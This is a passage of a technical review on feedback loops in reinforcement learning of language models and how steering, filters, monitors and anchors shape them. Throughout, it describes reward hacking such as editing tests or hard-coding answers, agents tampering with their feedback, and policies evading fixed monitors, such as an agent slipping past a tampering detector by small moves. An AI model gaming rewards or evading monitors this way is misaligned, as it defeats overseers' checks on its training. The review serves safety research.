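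The correction requires a generator that can produce everything the learner can. A clean language model meets this requirement because it gives every token some probability. Adding a filter that blocks certain outputs breaks the requirement, because reweighting the samples can't make up for text that is never generated.

The trainer can also apply exact importance weights to steered rollouts if it records the probability the steered model gave each token. The weighted update then matches, on average, an update on clean rollouts from the current model. But if steering made a rare cheat a third as likely, each remaining cheat would count about three times as much, so the correction would remove the suppression of cheating along with the bias.

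The main problem is variance, because the weight of a rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the learner gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 5% higher than the generator did, the weight is 1.05^1000, or about 10²¹, and that one rollout would dominate the update.

Errors in both directions partly cancel, but the weights still vary too much over long rollouts. If the per-token ratios are independent with a mean of 1 and a variance of v, the average squared weight over T tokens is (1 + v)^T. When each ratio is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, this is about 12 for 1,000 tokens, so a batch of 256 rollouts is equivalent to roughly 21 unweighted ones. With ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, it is about 21,000, and the batch is equivalent to less than one unweighted rollout.

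Trainers usually weight each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. This keeps the variance manageable, but it corrects only the probability of the next token, not the probability of the text before it. If the frozen copy begins to edit the tests in 1% of rollouts and the learner would do so in 20%, the tokens that follow in those rollouts should count 20 times as much, but their own ratios don't include this factor.

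The error matters more in long rollouts. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), classical bounds on the error grow with the square of a rollout's length and guarantee nothing for long tasks. The paper's method drops whole rollouts when the two models' predictions differ too much.

### Truncation and clipping

Even a single token's ratio can be very large, so most trainers limit it, which introduces bias. Suppose the learner chooses token X 60% of the time and the sampler chooses it 20% of the time. Every outcome earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the trainer subtracts no baseline. Without a limit, the ratio is 3 for X and 0.5 for everything else.

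| Weighting | Average push on X's log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −0.40 |
| Exact | 0 |
| Truncated at 2 | −0.08 |

Without importance weights, the learner drifts towards the sampler. Using truncated weights leaves a fifth of that drift, and score centering removes the rest. Marek and Ryabinin show how to combine score centering with any truncation rule. For score centering, recording only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens worked as well as recording all of them.

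When the generator is a frozen copy, truncation also weakens the correction more and more as the learner comes to favour a behaviour that the copy rarely shows. Suppose again that the copy starts to cheat 1% of the time and the learner would do so 20% of the time. The exact weight on that decision is 20, so with a limit of 2, any penalty for starting to cheat is ten times too weak.

The best place to truncate depends on how confident the model is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gap between two engines as a shift in log-odds, as the drift model does for a safety component. If the trainer gives a token probability p, and its log-odds are higher than the sampler's by e, the ratio is

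k = p + (1 − p)·exp(e).

A shift that triples the odds gives a ratio of 2 when p is 0.5, but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore acts mainly on tokens the model is unsure about. Yu and colleagues instead limit the shift, by capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). They set λ = 2.3, so the cap is 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.02 at p = 0.99.

Three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, were trained on grade-school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three seeds.

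| Token weights | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Drop tokens outside a range | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Exact weights did slightly worse than no weights on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which is consistent with their high variance. But truncating the weights too much can leave a model worse than it was before training. Training with a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the first model's accuracy from 28.93% to 8.88%.

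Clipping in PPO and GRPO compares the current policy with a recent snapshot, π_old, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio of their token probabilities leaves a narrow range. If a frozen copy replaces the snapshot, clipping can stop learning. Suppose the frozen copy gives a good token a probability of 10%, the latest snapshot gives it 20% and the current policy gives it 22%. Measured from the frozen copy, the ratio is 2.2, so a clipping limit of 1.2 blocks the update, even though the ratio measured from the snapshot is only 1.1.

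A *decoupled* PPO objective separates the two comparisons. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, write it for one token as

(π_old/μ) · min(r·A, clip(r)·A), where r = π_θ/π_old.

The first factor corrects for the generator, and clipping the second limits how far the learner moves from the snapshot. In the example, the factors are 2 and 1.1, so learning continues.

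*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) points out that decoupling assumes a single generator for each rollout, whereas some systems update the weights during a long rollout. Generating from a frozen copy avoids that problem. In *AsyncOPD* (2026), which studies distilling a teacher into a student using the student's own outputs, decoupled PPO did not consistently outperform simpler importance weighting on stale data.

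### How small gaps destabilize training

Even a clean generator with the current weights isn't perfectly on-policy, because the sampling and training engines compute slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the effect with VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly.

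The training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed only in their engine. With an ordinary engine, the training reward rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534.

The same paper compares recomputing the old policy's probabilities for GRPO's ratio in the trainer with using those the sampler recorded. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With an ordinary engine and recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but didn't collapse further. Truncating the weights and rejecting whole rollouts with a large total mismatch together came close to VeXact's results.

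The choice between recorded and recomputed probabilities also matters for safety components. If a trainer recomputes the probabilities of steered rollouts with steering off, they don't reflect the steering, so the ratio can't correct for it. The recorded probabilities include the effect of steering, but using them brings back the variance problem.

Larger gaps cause faster collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while storing the sampler's numbers at lower and lower precision. With 8-bit numbers, uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy. When they stored the sampler's cache of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering and truncated weights reached 52% and 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. They made the gaps unusually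 large so that failures would appear in short runs, and argue that milder gaps can do the same damage over more steps.

The mismatch can also grow during training. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the mismatch adds false signals to the objective, and training on those signals increases the mismatch. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent training from collapsing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also treats the mismatch as changing with the policy, and reports that reducing the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthened kept training stable.

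None of these experiments included a safety component, but they show that a small gap can be harmful if it persists. A developer therefore can't assume that a weak steering vector is safe just because it changes most token probabilities only slightly.

### How old a generator can be

A frozen copy becomes less like the learner throughout training, but methods designed for off-policy data can tolerate a large gap. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) varied how often the generator received the learner's weights while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, which needs no importance weights. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems and the GPT-4-judged win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

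| Generator | Mathematics accuracy | Instruction-following win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Frozen throughout | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The permanently frozen generator gave about half the improvement of one updated at every step. In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps recovered the rest.

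Ritter and colleagues went further, with lags of up to 400 gradient steps and no importance weights. Their method fits the learner to a target that depends on the current generator:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how closely the learner must stay to the generator. After a fixed number of steps, the learner's weights replace the generator's. On a coding benchmark, the method matched an existing GRPO-trained model with about a third as many generated answers. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) gives one reason why methods without importance weights can succeed. Their effective target can be more cautious than the formula suggests, which tempers the largest advantages.

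The target also shows why updating the generator matters. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of rollouts and honestly fails in the rest, and cheating gets 3 more reward than failing. With β = 3, fitting the target exactly multiplies the odds of cheating by about 2.7, so the rate rises to 2.7%. If the generator stays frozen, the rate stops there. If the updated learner replaces the generator after each fit, the rate reaches 60% after five fits. A correct solution gets the same reward as a cheat, so a frozen generator would limit honest progress in the same way. This may partly explain why fully frozen generators did worse in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

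How old a generator can acceptably be therefore depends on the learning rule. *StaleFlow* (2026) warns that unlimited lag can harm convergence, and in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older rollouts slowed early learning. When Marek and Ryabinin updated the sampler only every 64 steps, score centering worked best with truncated or masked importance weights. Score centering stops the pull towards the sampler, but it still measures which outputs earn reward under the sampler's distribution, which is misleading when the learner has moved far from the sampler.

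### Text from outside the model

A developer could also take clean training text from a more trusted model or from people. Such text can be much further from the policy than an old copy's output, and imitating it can make later RL worse. *InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) compared several ways to prepare Qwen3-4B-Instruct for RL on very hard mathematics problems. One method fine-tuned the model on reference solutions written by people or by Gemini. Another showed the model its own failed attempt and a reference solution, asked it to replace the first wrong step, and then fine-tuned it on the attempt before that step followed by the correction. The corrections were usually under 200 tokens long, while full attempts averaged nearly 7,000, so most of the training text was the model's own.

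| Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning or RL | 21.17 |
| RL alone | 28.26 |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 20.76 |
| Corrected steps, then RL | 33.72 |

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions cancelled all the benefit of RL. It also made the model's next-token choices more random (higher entropy). Yang, Bai and colleagues argue that imitating improbable text takes probability away from tokens the model used to favour without concentrating it firmly on new ones. RL then starts from overly random rollouts. Longer fine-tuning can reduce the randomness but disrupts the model's existing ways of reasoning. Across the methods they compared, less probable training text was generally associated with worse results, although they note that this doesn't establish the cause.

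Imitating unfamiliar text can also erode unrelated skills. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mathematics solutions, which lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 17.3%. When they first rewrote the solutions to be more probable under the original model, the score fell by only 5.2%, and the model improved at mathematics nearly as much as it had with the unmodified solutions.

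A frozen copy of the learner has neither problem at the start of training, because its text is exactly what the learner would write. The risk increases as the two diverge. Both experiments concern imitation, so they are weaker evidence about methods that weight or compare rollouts.

### Unsafe behaviour in clean rollouts

Clean rollouts contain the behaviour the component was there to prevent. How serious this problem is depends on the component's purpose. If it is meant to stop the model from learning to cheat, some cheating in the data can be useful, because a penalty directly discourages a behaviour only when rollouts contain it. But if the component is meant to prevent harm during training, generating rollouts without it removes that protection. For instance, the simulated drones described earlier broke constraints in most training steps without a filter and almost never with one.

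Sandboxing, or running rollouts where actions can't affect anything outside the environment, can also provide that protection. It lets the trainer observe and penalize unsafe actions. But the policy can still learn an unsafe action that earns reward, so the reward has to be right. Sandboxing also rules out tasks that need live systems, and a policy may learn to behave well only where it is checked, as the evolution strategies did in Langlois and Everitt's test with a supervisor.

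A frozen copy from before training may rarely show the behaviour. At the untrained model's 0.09% rate in the December benchmark, 200 steps of 256 rollouts would contain about 46 attempts to cheat. However, the training data are then of little use for monitoring the learner, which could become more inclined to cheat without any increase in cheating in the frozen copy's rollouts. To detect this, the developer has to generate separate test rollouts from the learner, preferably in a sandbox, and keep them out of the training data.

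Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the frozen copy at intervals recovers much of the lost performance, but these updates also restore the feedback loop. In the drift model with a suppressing component in the fit, the policy's log-odds of cheating rise once for each new generator instead of once per round. If the developer updates the generator after every 20 rounds, the log-odds rise in rounds 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81, so the policy reaches the 71% cheating rate in round 81 instead of round 5.

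The developer could test the learner before each generator update and keep the old generator if the learner cheats too often. This would stop the increase once the test detected it, but the learner would train on older and older data. The test would also be a safety component that responds to the policy, and any cheating it missed would enter the next generator's rollouts.

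## Intervening in the update, and damping the loop

Developers can let the current policy generate training data without interference and instead change how the trainer fits the weights, what the feedback is about, or what input the monitor receives. They can also leave every part of the loop in place and weaken the feedback until the loop stabilizes.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds a direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. If a layer's activation is h, the trainer computes the loss with h + s·v, where s is the steering strength and v might be a direction for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of the truth). The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights have to supply less of it to match the training data.

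The drift model gives a simple version of this. Let D be the log-odds of the trait in the training data, d the amount that steering adds, and L′ the trained model's log-odds without the steering vector. A good fit requires L′ + d = D, so L′ = D − d. Suppose a model shows the trait in 1% of its outputs and half of the training examples contain it. Ordinary training raises the rate to 50%. Training with steering that multiplies the odds by 99 keeps the rate without the vector at 1%, and steering that multiplies them by 300 lowers it to 0.3%.

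If the model wrote the training data itself, D equals its current log-odds L. There is no trait to guard against, and any steering makes the model drift the opposite way, to L − d. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests this case by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own answers to medical questions. The model's trait scores didn't rise without steering. With steering, its scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, while its score for "evil", already near zero, stayed there. Training on correct medical answers from another source had the same effects, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed.

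The drift was therefore in the predicted direction, but the experiment used supervised training on a fixed set of answers. This corresponds to a frozen generator, where the shift happens only once. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift would accumulate if each new model generated the next dataset.

The same post compares preventative steering with steering after training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 recent facts raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, at which point accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training.

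These benefits may not carry over to GRPO. If steering multiplied each whole rollout's probability by a fixed factor, the mean baseline that prevents harmful drift would also cancel steering's effect on the update, removing the protection. Real steering doesn't act like a fixed factor, so it may still have some effect, but the calculation doesn't show whether that effect would be protective.

### Inoculation prompting

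Inoculation prompting supplies the unwanted behaviour through an instruction instead of a vector. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in four supervised settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they fine-tuned a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, and added a request for such a solution to each training prompt. When tested without the request, the model hard-coded less and solved more problems than one trained on ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was hard-coded.

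Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 when the original model followed the instruction. But small changes in wording mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Two of the six models tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

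Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona. They set each method's strength so that both interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The table gives the cosine between the training signal and the "evil" direction, measured before training. A positive value means training strengthens the trait. Another language model scored the trait from 0 to 100.

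| Measurement | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal along the "evil" direction | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | +0.0023 |
| Loss on the "evil" answers | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| "Evil" score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Effect on a model that was already "evil", relative to no defence | – | −61.0 | −0.7 |

Steering reverses the signal along the trait direction, while inoculation moves it close to zero. This fits the last row, where only steering removes much of a trait the model already has. Inoculation reduced an existing trait somewhat more with a single fixed prompt than with one chosen at random from three, but still far less than steering did.

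The loss figures support the drift model's account of steering. Across the steering strengths that Grant and colleagues tried, the loss was lowest near the point where the signal along the trait direction changed sign. At that strength, the vector supplies about as much of the trait as is needed to fit the data. Beyond it, the loss rises and training pushes the trait down. But the drift model isn't accurate in detail. The strength in the table is well beyond that point, so the drift model predicts that the trained model would end up less "evil" than it began, but its score rose to 33.3.

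The signal along this one direction also doesn't fully explain either defence. Forcing it to oppose the trait during training, with no vector or prompt, reduced the final score from 90.0 to 0.5. But setting it to zero left the score at 89.6, so inoculation can't work just by bringing the signal close to zero. When Grant and colleagues kept forcing the signal in either direction for more than one pass through the data, the activations moved far along the trait direction and the outputs became incoherent. Excessive preventative steering had the same effect.

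In RL, the inoculation prompt can be present during both generation and the update, or only during the update. Wichers and colleagues left RL to future work but suggested using the prompt only during the update. If the prompt then acts like a fixed factor on whole rollouts, the mean baseline cancels its effect, as with steering. If the prompt is also present during generation, the sampler and learner match, but the rollouts may contain more cheating than usual. The developer then relies on the model not cheating once the prompt is removed.

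Published results on inoculation in RL disagree. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt during training, and almost never without it at test time. Inoculation was much less successful in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the coding task from the December benchmark. After inoculation, the model cheated on 23% to 45% of problems, depending on the test prompt, compared with 42% to 55% after ordinary GRPO. The two papers used different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differ.

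How well a training prompt confines the learned behaviour may depend partly on how unusual the prompt is. In supervised experiments with 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues compared the activations under each training prompt with those under the model's default prompt. The more the activations differed, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the training prompt (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B). Earlier training can weaken this confinement. A model that learned to hack under the default prompt before being trained to hack under another prompt hacked at similar rates under all prompts. In a loop with many rounds, a prompt could therefore become less protective as the policy changes.

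Confined behaviour may still return under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misaligned behaviour behind contextual triggers. A low cheating rate under one test prompt is therefore weak evidence that the policy has not learned to cheat.

### Decoupled approval

Feedback can also be wrong because the policy has corrupted it, for instance by changing the stored score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this by asking for feedback on an action that the agent doesn't take.

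1. In state s, the policy draws an action a, and the system executes it.
2. The policy independently draws a second action k from the same probabilities. The system doesn't execute this one.
3. A supervisor scores how good k would be in state s, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The trainer moves the weights along the score times ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

Suppose executing a leads to a state where the feedback channel adds c to every score. If δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval, the average update is

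E[δ(s, k)·∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c]·E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)].

The second term factors because the policy draws a and k independently. It is zero because ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The average update is therefore the same as if no one had changed the feedback.

In an invented example, honest work has an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next score. The policy tampers half the time. In standard training, tampering scores 5 and work scores 1, so the average gradient on the log-odds of tampering is +1. With decoupling, the score for either action includes the extra 5 half the time. Tampering then scores an average of 2.5 and work 3.5, so the gradient is −0.25.

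Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change its score by pushing them. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it earned.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
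| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with rewards the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval itself, because an agent that maximises approval one step at a time gains nothing by setting up a later chance to tamper. Decoupling mainly removed the incentive to tamper when a chance arose. The results are averages over two random seeds, and the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the scores were more reliable than a person's judgment might be.

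Decoupled approval stops an executed action from influencing the feedback on that same action. It would also keep a filter or steering vector out of the update if the filter or vector acted only on executed actions and the policy sampled the query action k without it. The filter or vector would still influence which states the agent reaches, and so which questions the supervisor answers.

The guarantee fails if tampering raises the scores of some actions more than others. An action would still score higher if it made the supervisor approve of that action in particular. The supervisor also has to judge actions without seeing their results. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner said that step-by-step approval can discourage plans that tamper over several steps, but that the agent may still seek approval by bad means within a single step. This limit matters for language models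 if one step is a whole response.

### Frozen monitors

A developer can keep a monitor from changing with the policy by freezing both the monitor and the model that supplies its activations, as Parekh and Goyal did in their padding filter. This rules out representation evasion, but the policy can still write text that exploits the monitor's existing errors. Wong and colleagues saw this kind of evasion first in their runs.

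In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct claims that a probe had flagged as likely hallucinations. The reward came from other probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the reward probes, though they caution that further optimization might still lead to evasion. The reward probes also selected good corrections about equally well from the policy's activations and from the frozen copy's. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, mostly by finding and correcting claims as the model wrote. The trained policy alone produced only 10% fewer.

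The tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues tested shows how a policy can evade a fixed monitor. They trained it on recorded episodes, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not been trained on. They then used it to penalize a new agent for tampering and end the episode. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

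Training against a frozen monitor, like training against an imperfect fixed filter, may settle on a policy that exploits the monitor's mistakes. A stronger monitor can help. The language models that Wong and colleagues used as judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. A frozen copy may also become less reliable as the policy starts to write text unlike anything the copy would produce. Updating the copy would address this but would make the monitor depend on the policy again.

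### Anchoring to a reference model

Another approach is to accept the feedback and limit how far it can take the policy. An anchor penalises distance from a fixed reference model, usually the policy before RL. In the drift model, suppose each round's data pull the policy towards L + d, while an anchor of weight λ pulls it towards the reference's log-odds, L₀. If both penalties are squared distances, the best fit is

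L′ = (L + d + λL₀)/(1 + λ).

Setting L′ equal to L gives a resting point at L₀ + d/λ. The slope of the retraining map falls from 1 to 1/(1 + λ), so the loop converges for any positive weight λ. The table uses the threefold boost and a reference model that shows the behaviour 1% of the time.

| Anchor weight λ | Slope | Odds at the resting point | Rate at the resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | rises towards 100% |
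| 0.1 | 0.91 | 59,049 to 99 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |

With a weight of 0.5, the odds stop at nine times their starting value. With a weight of 0.1, the loop also settles, but the policy shows the behaviour almost all the time. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that the anchor is strong enough. A strong anchor also limits useful changes, because a good behaviour that grows by the same amount each round stops at the same distance from the reference.

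The anchor has to stay fixed. If the developer replaces it with the latest policy each time the loop settles at a weight of 0.5, the odds grow ninefold each time, and the rate goes from 1% to 8.3%, then 45%, then 88%. Lowering the learning rate or clipping each update against a recent snapshot only slows the drift, because neither pulls the policy back to a fixed point.

Zhao and colleagues compared two anchors in their GRPO experiments. The usual anchor penalises changes in the policy's outputs under the training prompt. Their alternative, *persona-preserving regularization*, penalises changes only under the model's default prompt, while GRPO trains the policy under a different prompt. They evaluated the results on four test prompts.

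| Training | Problems solved | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–43% | 0% |
| GRPO without an anchor | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| Anchor under the training prompt | 39–42% | 0% |
| Anchor under the default prompt | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

Both anchors prevented nearly all cheating, but only the second kept most of the gain in problem-solving accuracy. That gain was a few percentage points, and results varied by a similar amount between runs, so the difference in accuracy between the anchors is less certain than the reduction in cheating.

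These runs may not have reached their resting points. With an anchor under the training prompt, the policy with the highest penalised reward is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/anchor weight), like the target in Ritter and colleagues' method. Both of Zhao and colleagues' anchors had a weight of 0.05. If a cheat earns 3 more than an honest failure, as in the December benchmark, this policy's odds of cheating rather than failing honestly are e^60, or about 10²⁶, times the reference model's. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes this number, but cheating still dominates. The usual anchor therefore probably worked by keeping the hack too rare to be sampled and reinforced. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own anchor. A longer run, or one that began with some cheating, would be a harder test.

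Other work questions how precisely an anchor can target bad behaviour. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that general penalties for drift may reduce capabilities and be easy to evade. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), anchored training often couldn't both avoid hacking and learn the best policy. The paper's alternative method, which forecasts the effect of individual updates and filters out harmful ones, did reach the best return. But it applies to off-policy learners that estimate action values, so it doesn't transfer directly to GRPO.

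### Retraining on past data

Training on earlier rounds' data as well as the latest makes each new training set depend less on the current model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for supervised retraining, in a setting close to Mofakhami and colleagues' theory of neural networks. Retraining on the latest data alone converges if √ε·M/γ is below 1, and the paper shows that this limit can't be improved in general. In its analysis, averaging the last two datasets raises the limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155), and averaging more than two gives no better bound.

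Averaging can help with the overreacting monitor, where k = 2.5 made the policy's deviation change sign and grow by half in every round. If the learner instead fits the average of the last two rounds' data, the deviations that follow 1 and −1.5 are 0.38, 0.84, −0.91 and 0.05, and the swings gradually die out because data from opposite swings partly cancel. In this example, averaging makes the loop converge for any k between 0 and 3, instead of only between 0 and 2.

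Averaging helps much less when each round pushes in the same direction. If a loop multiplies every deviation by 1.1 per round, averaging only slows that growth to about 1.07 times per round. The loop still moves away from its stable point, so the limit of 1.155 isn't a safe guide for such loops. With the threefold boost, a rare behaviour would grow about 2.2-fold per round instead of threefold. In on-policy RL, the older rollouts would also need the off-policy corrections that frozen generators need.

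Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging does not change the stable points. If a loop's only stable point is a policy that cheats, training on past data can make the loop settle on that policy more reliably, but it can't make the policy honest.
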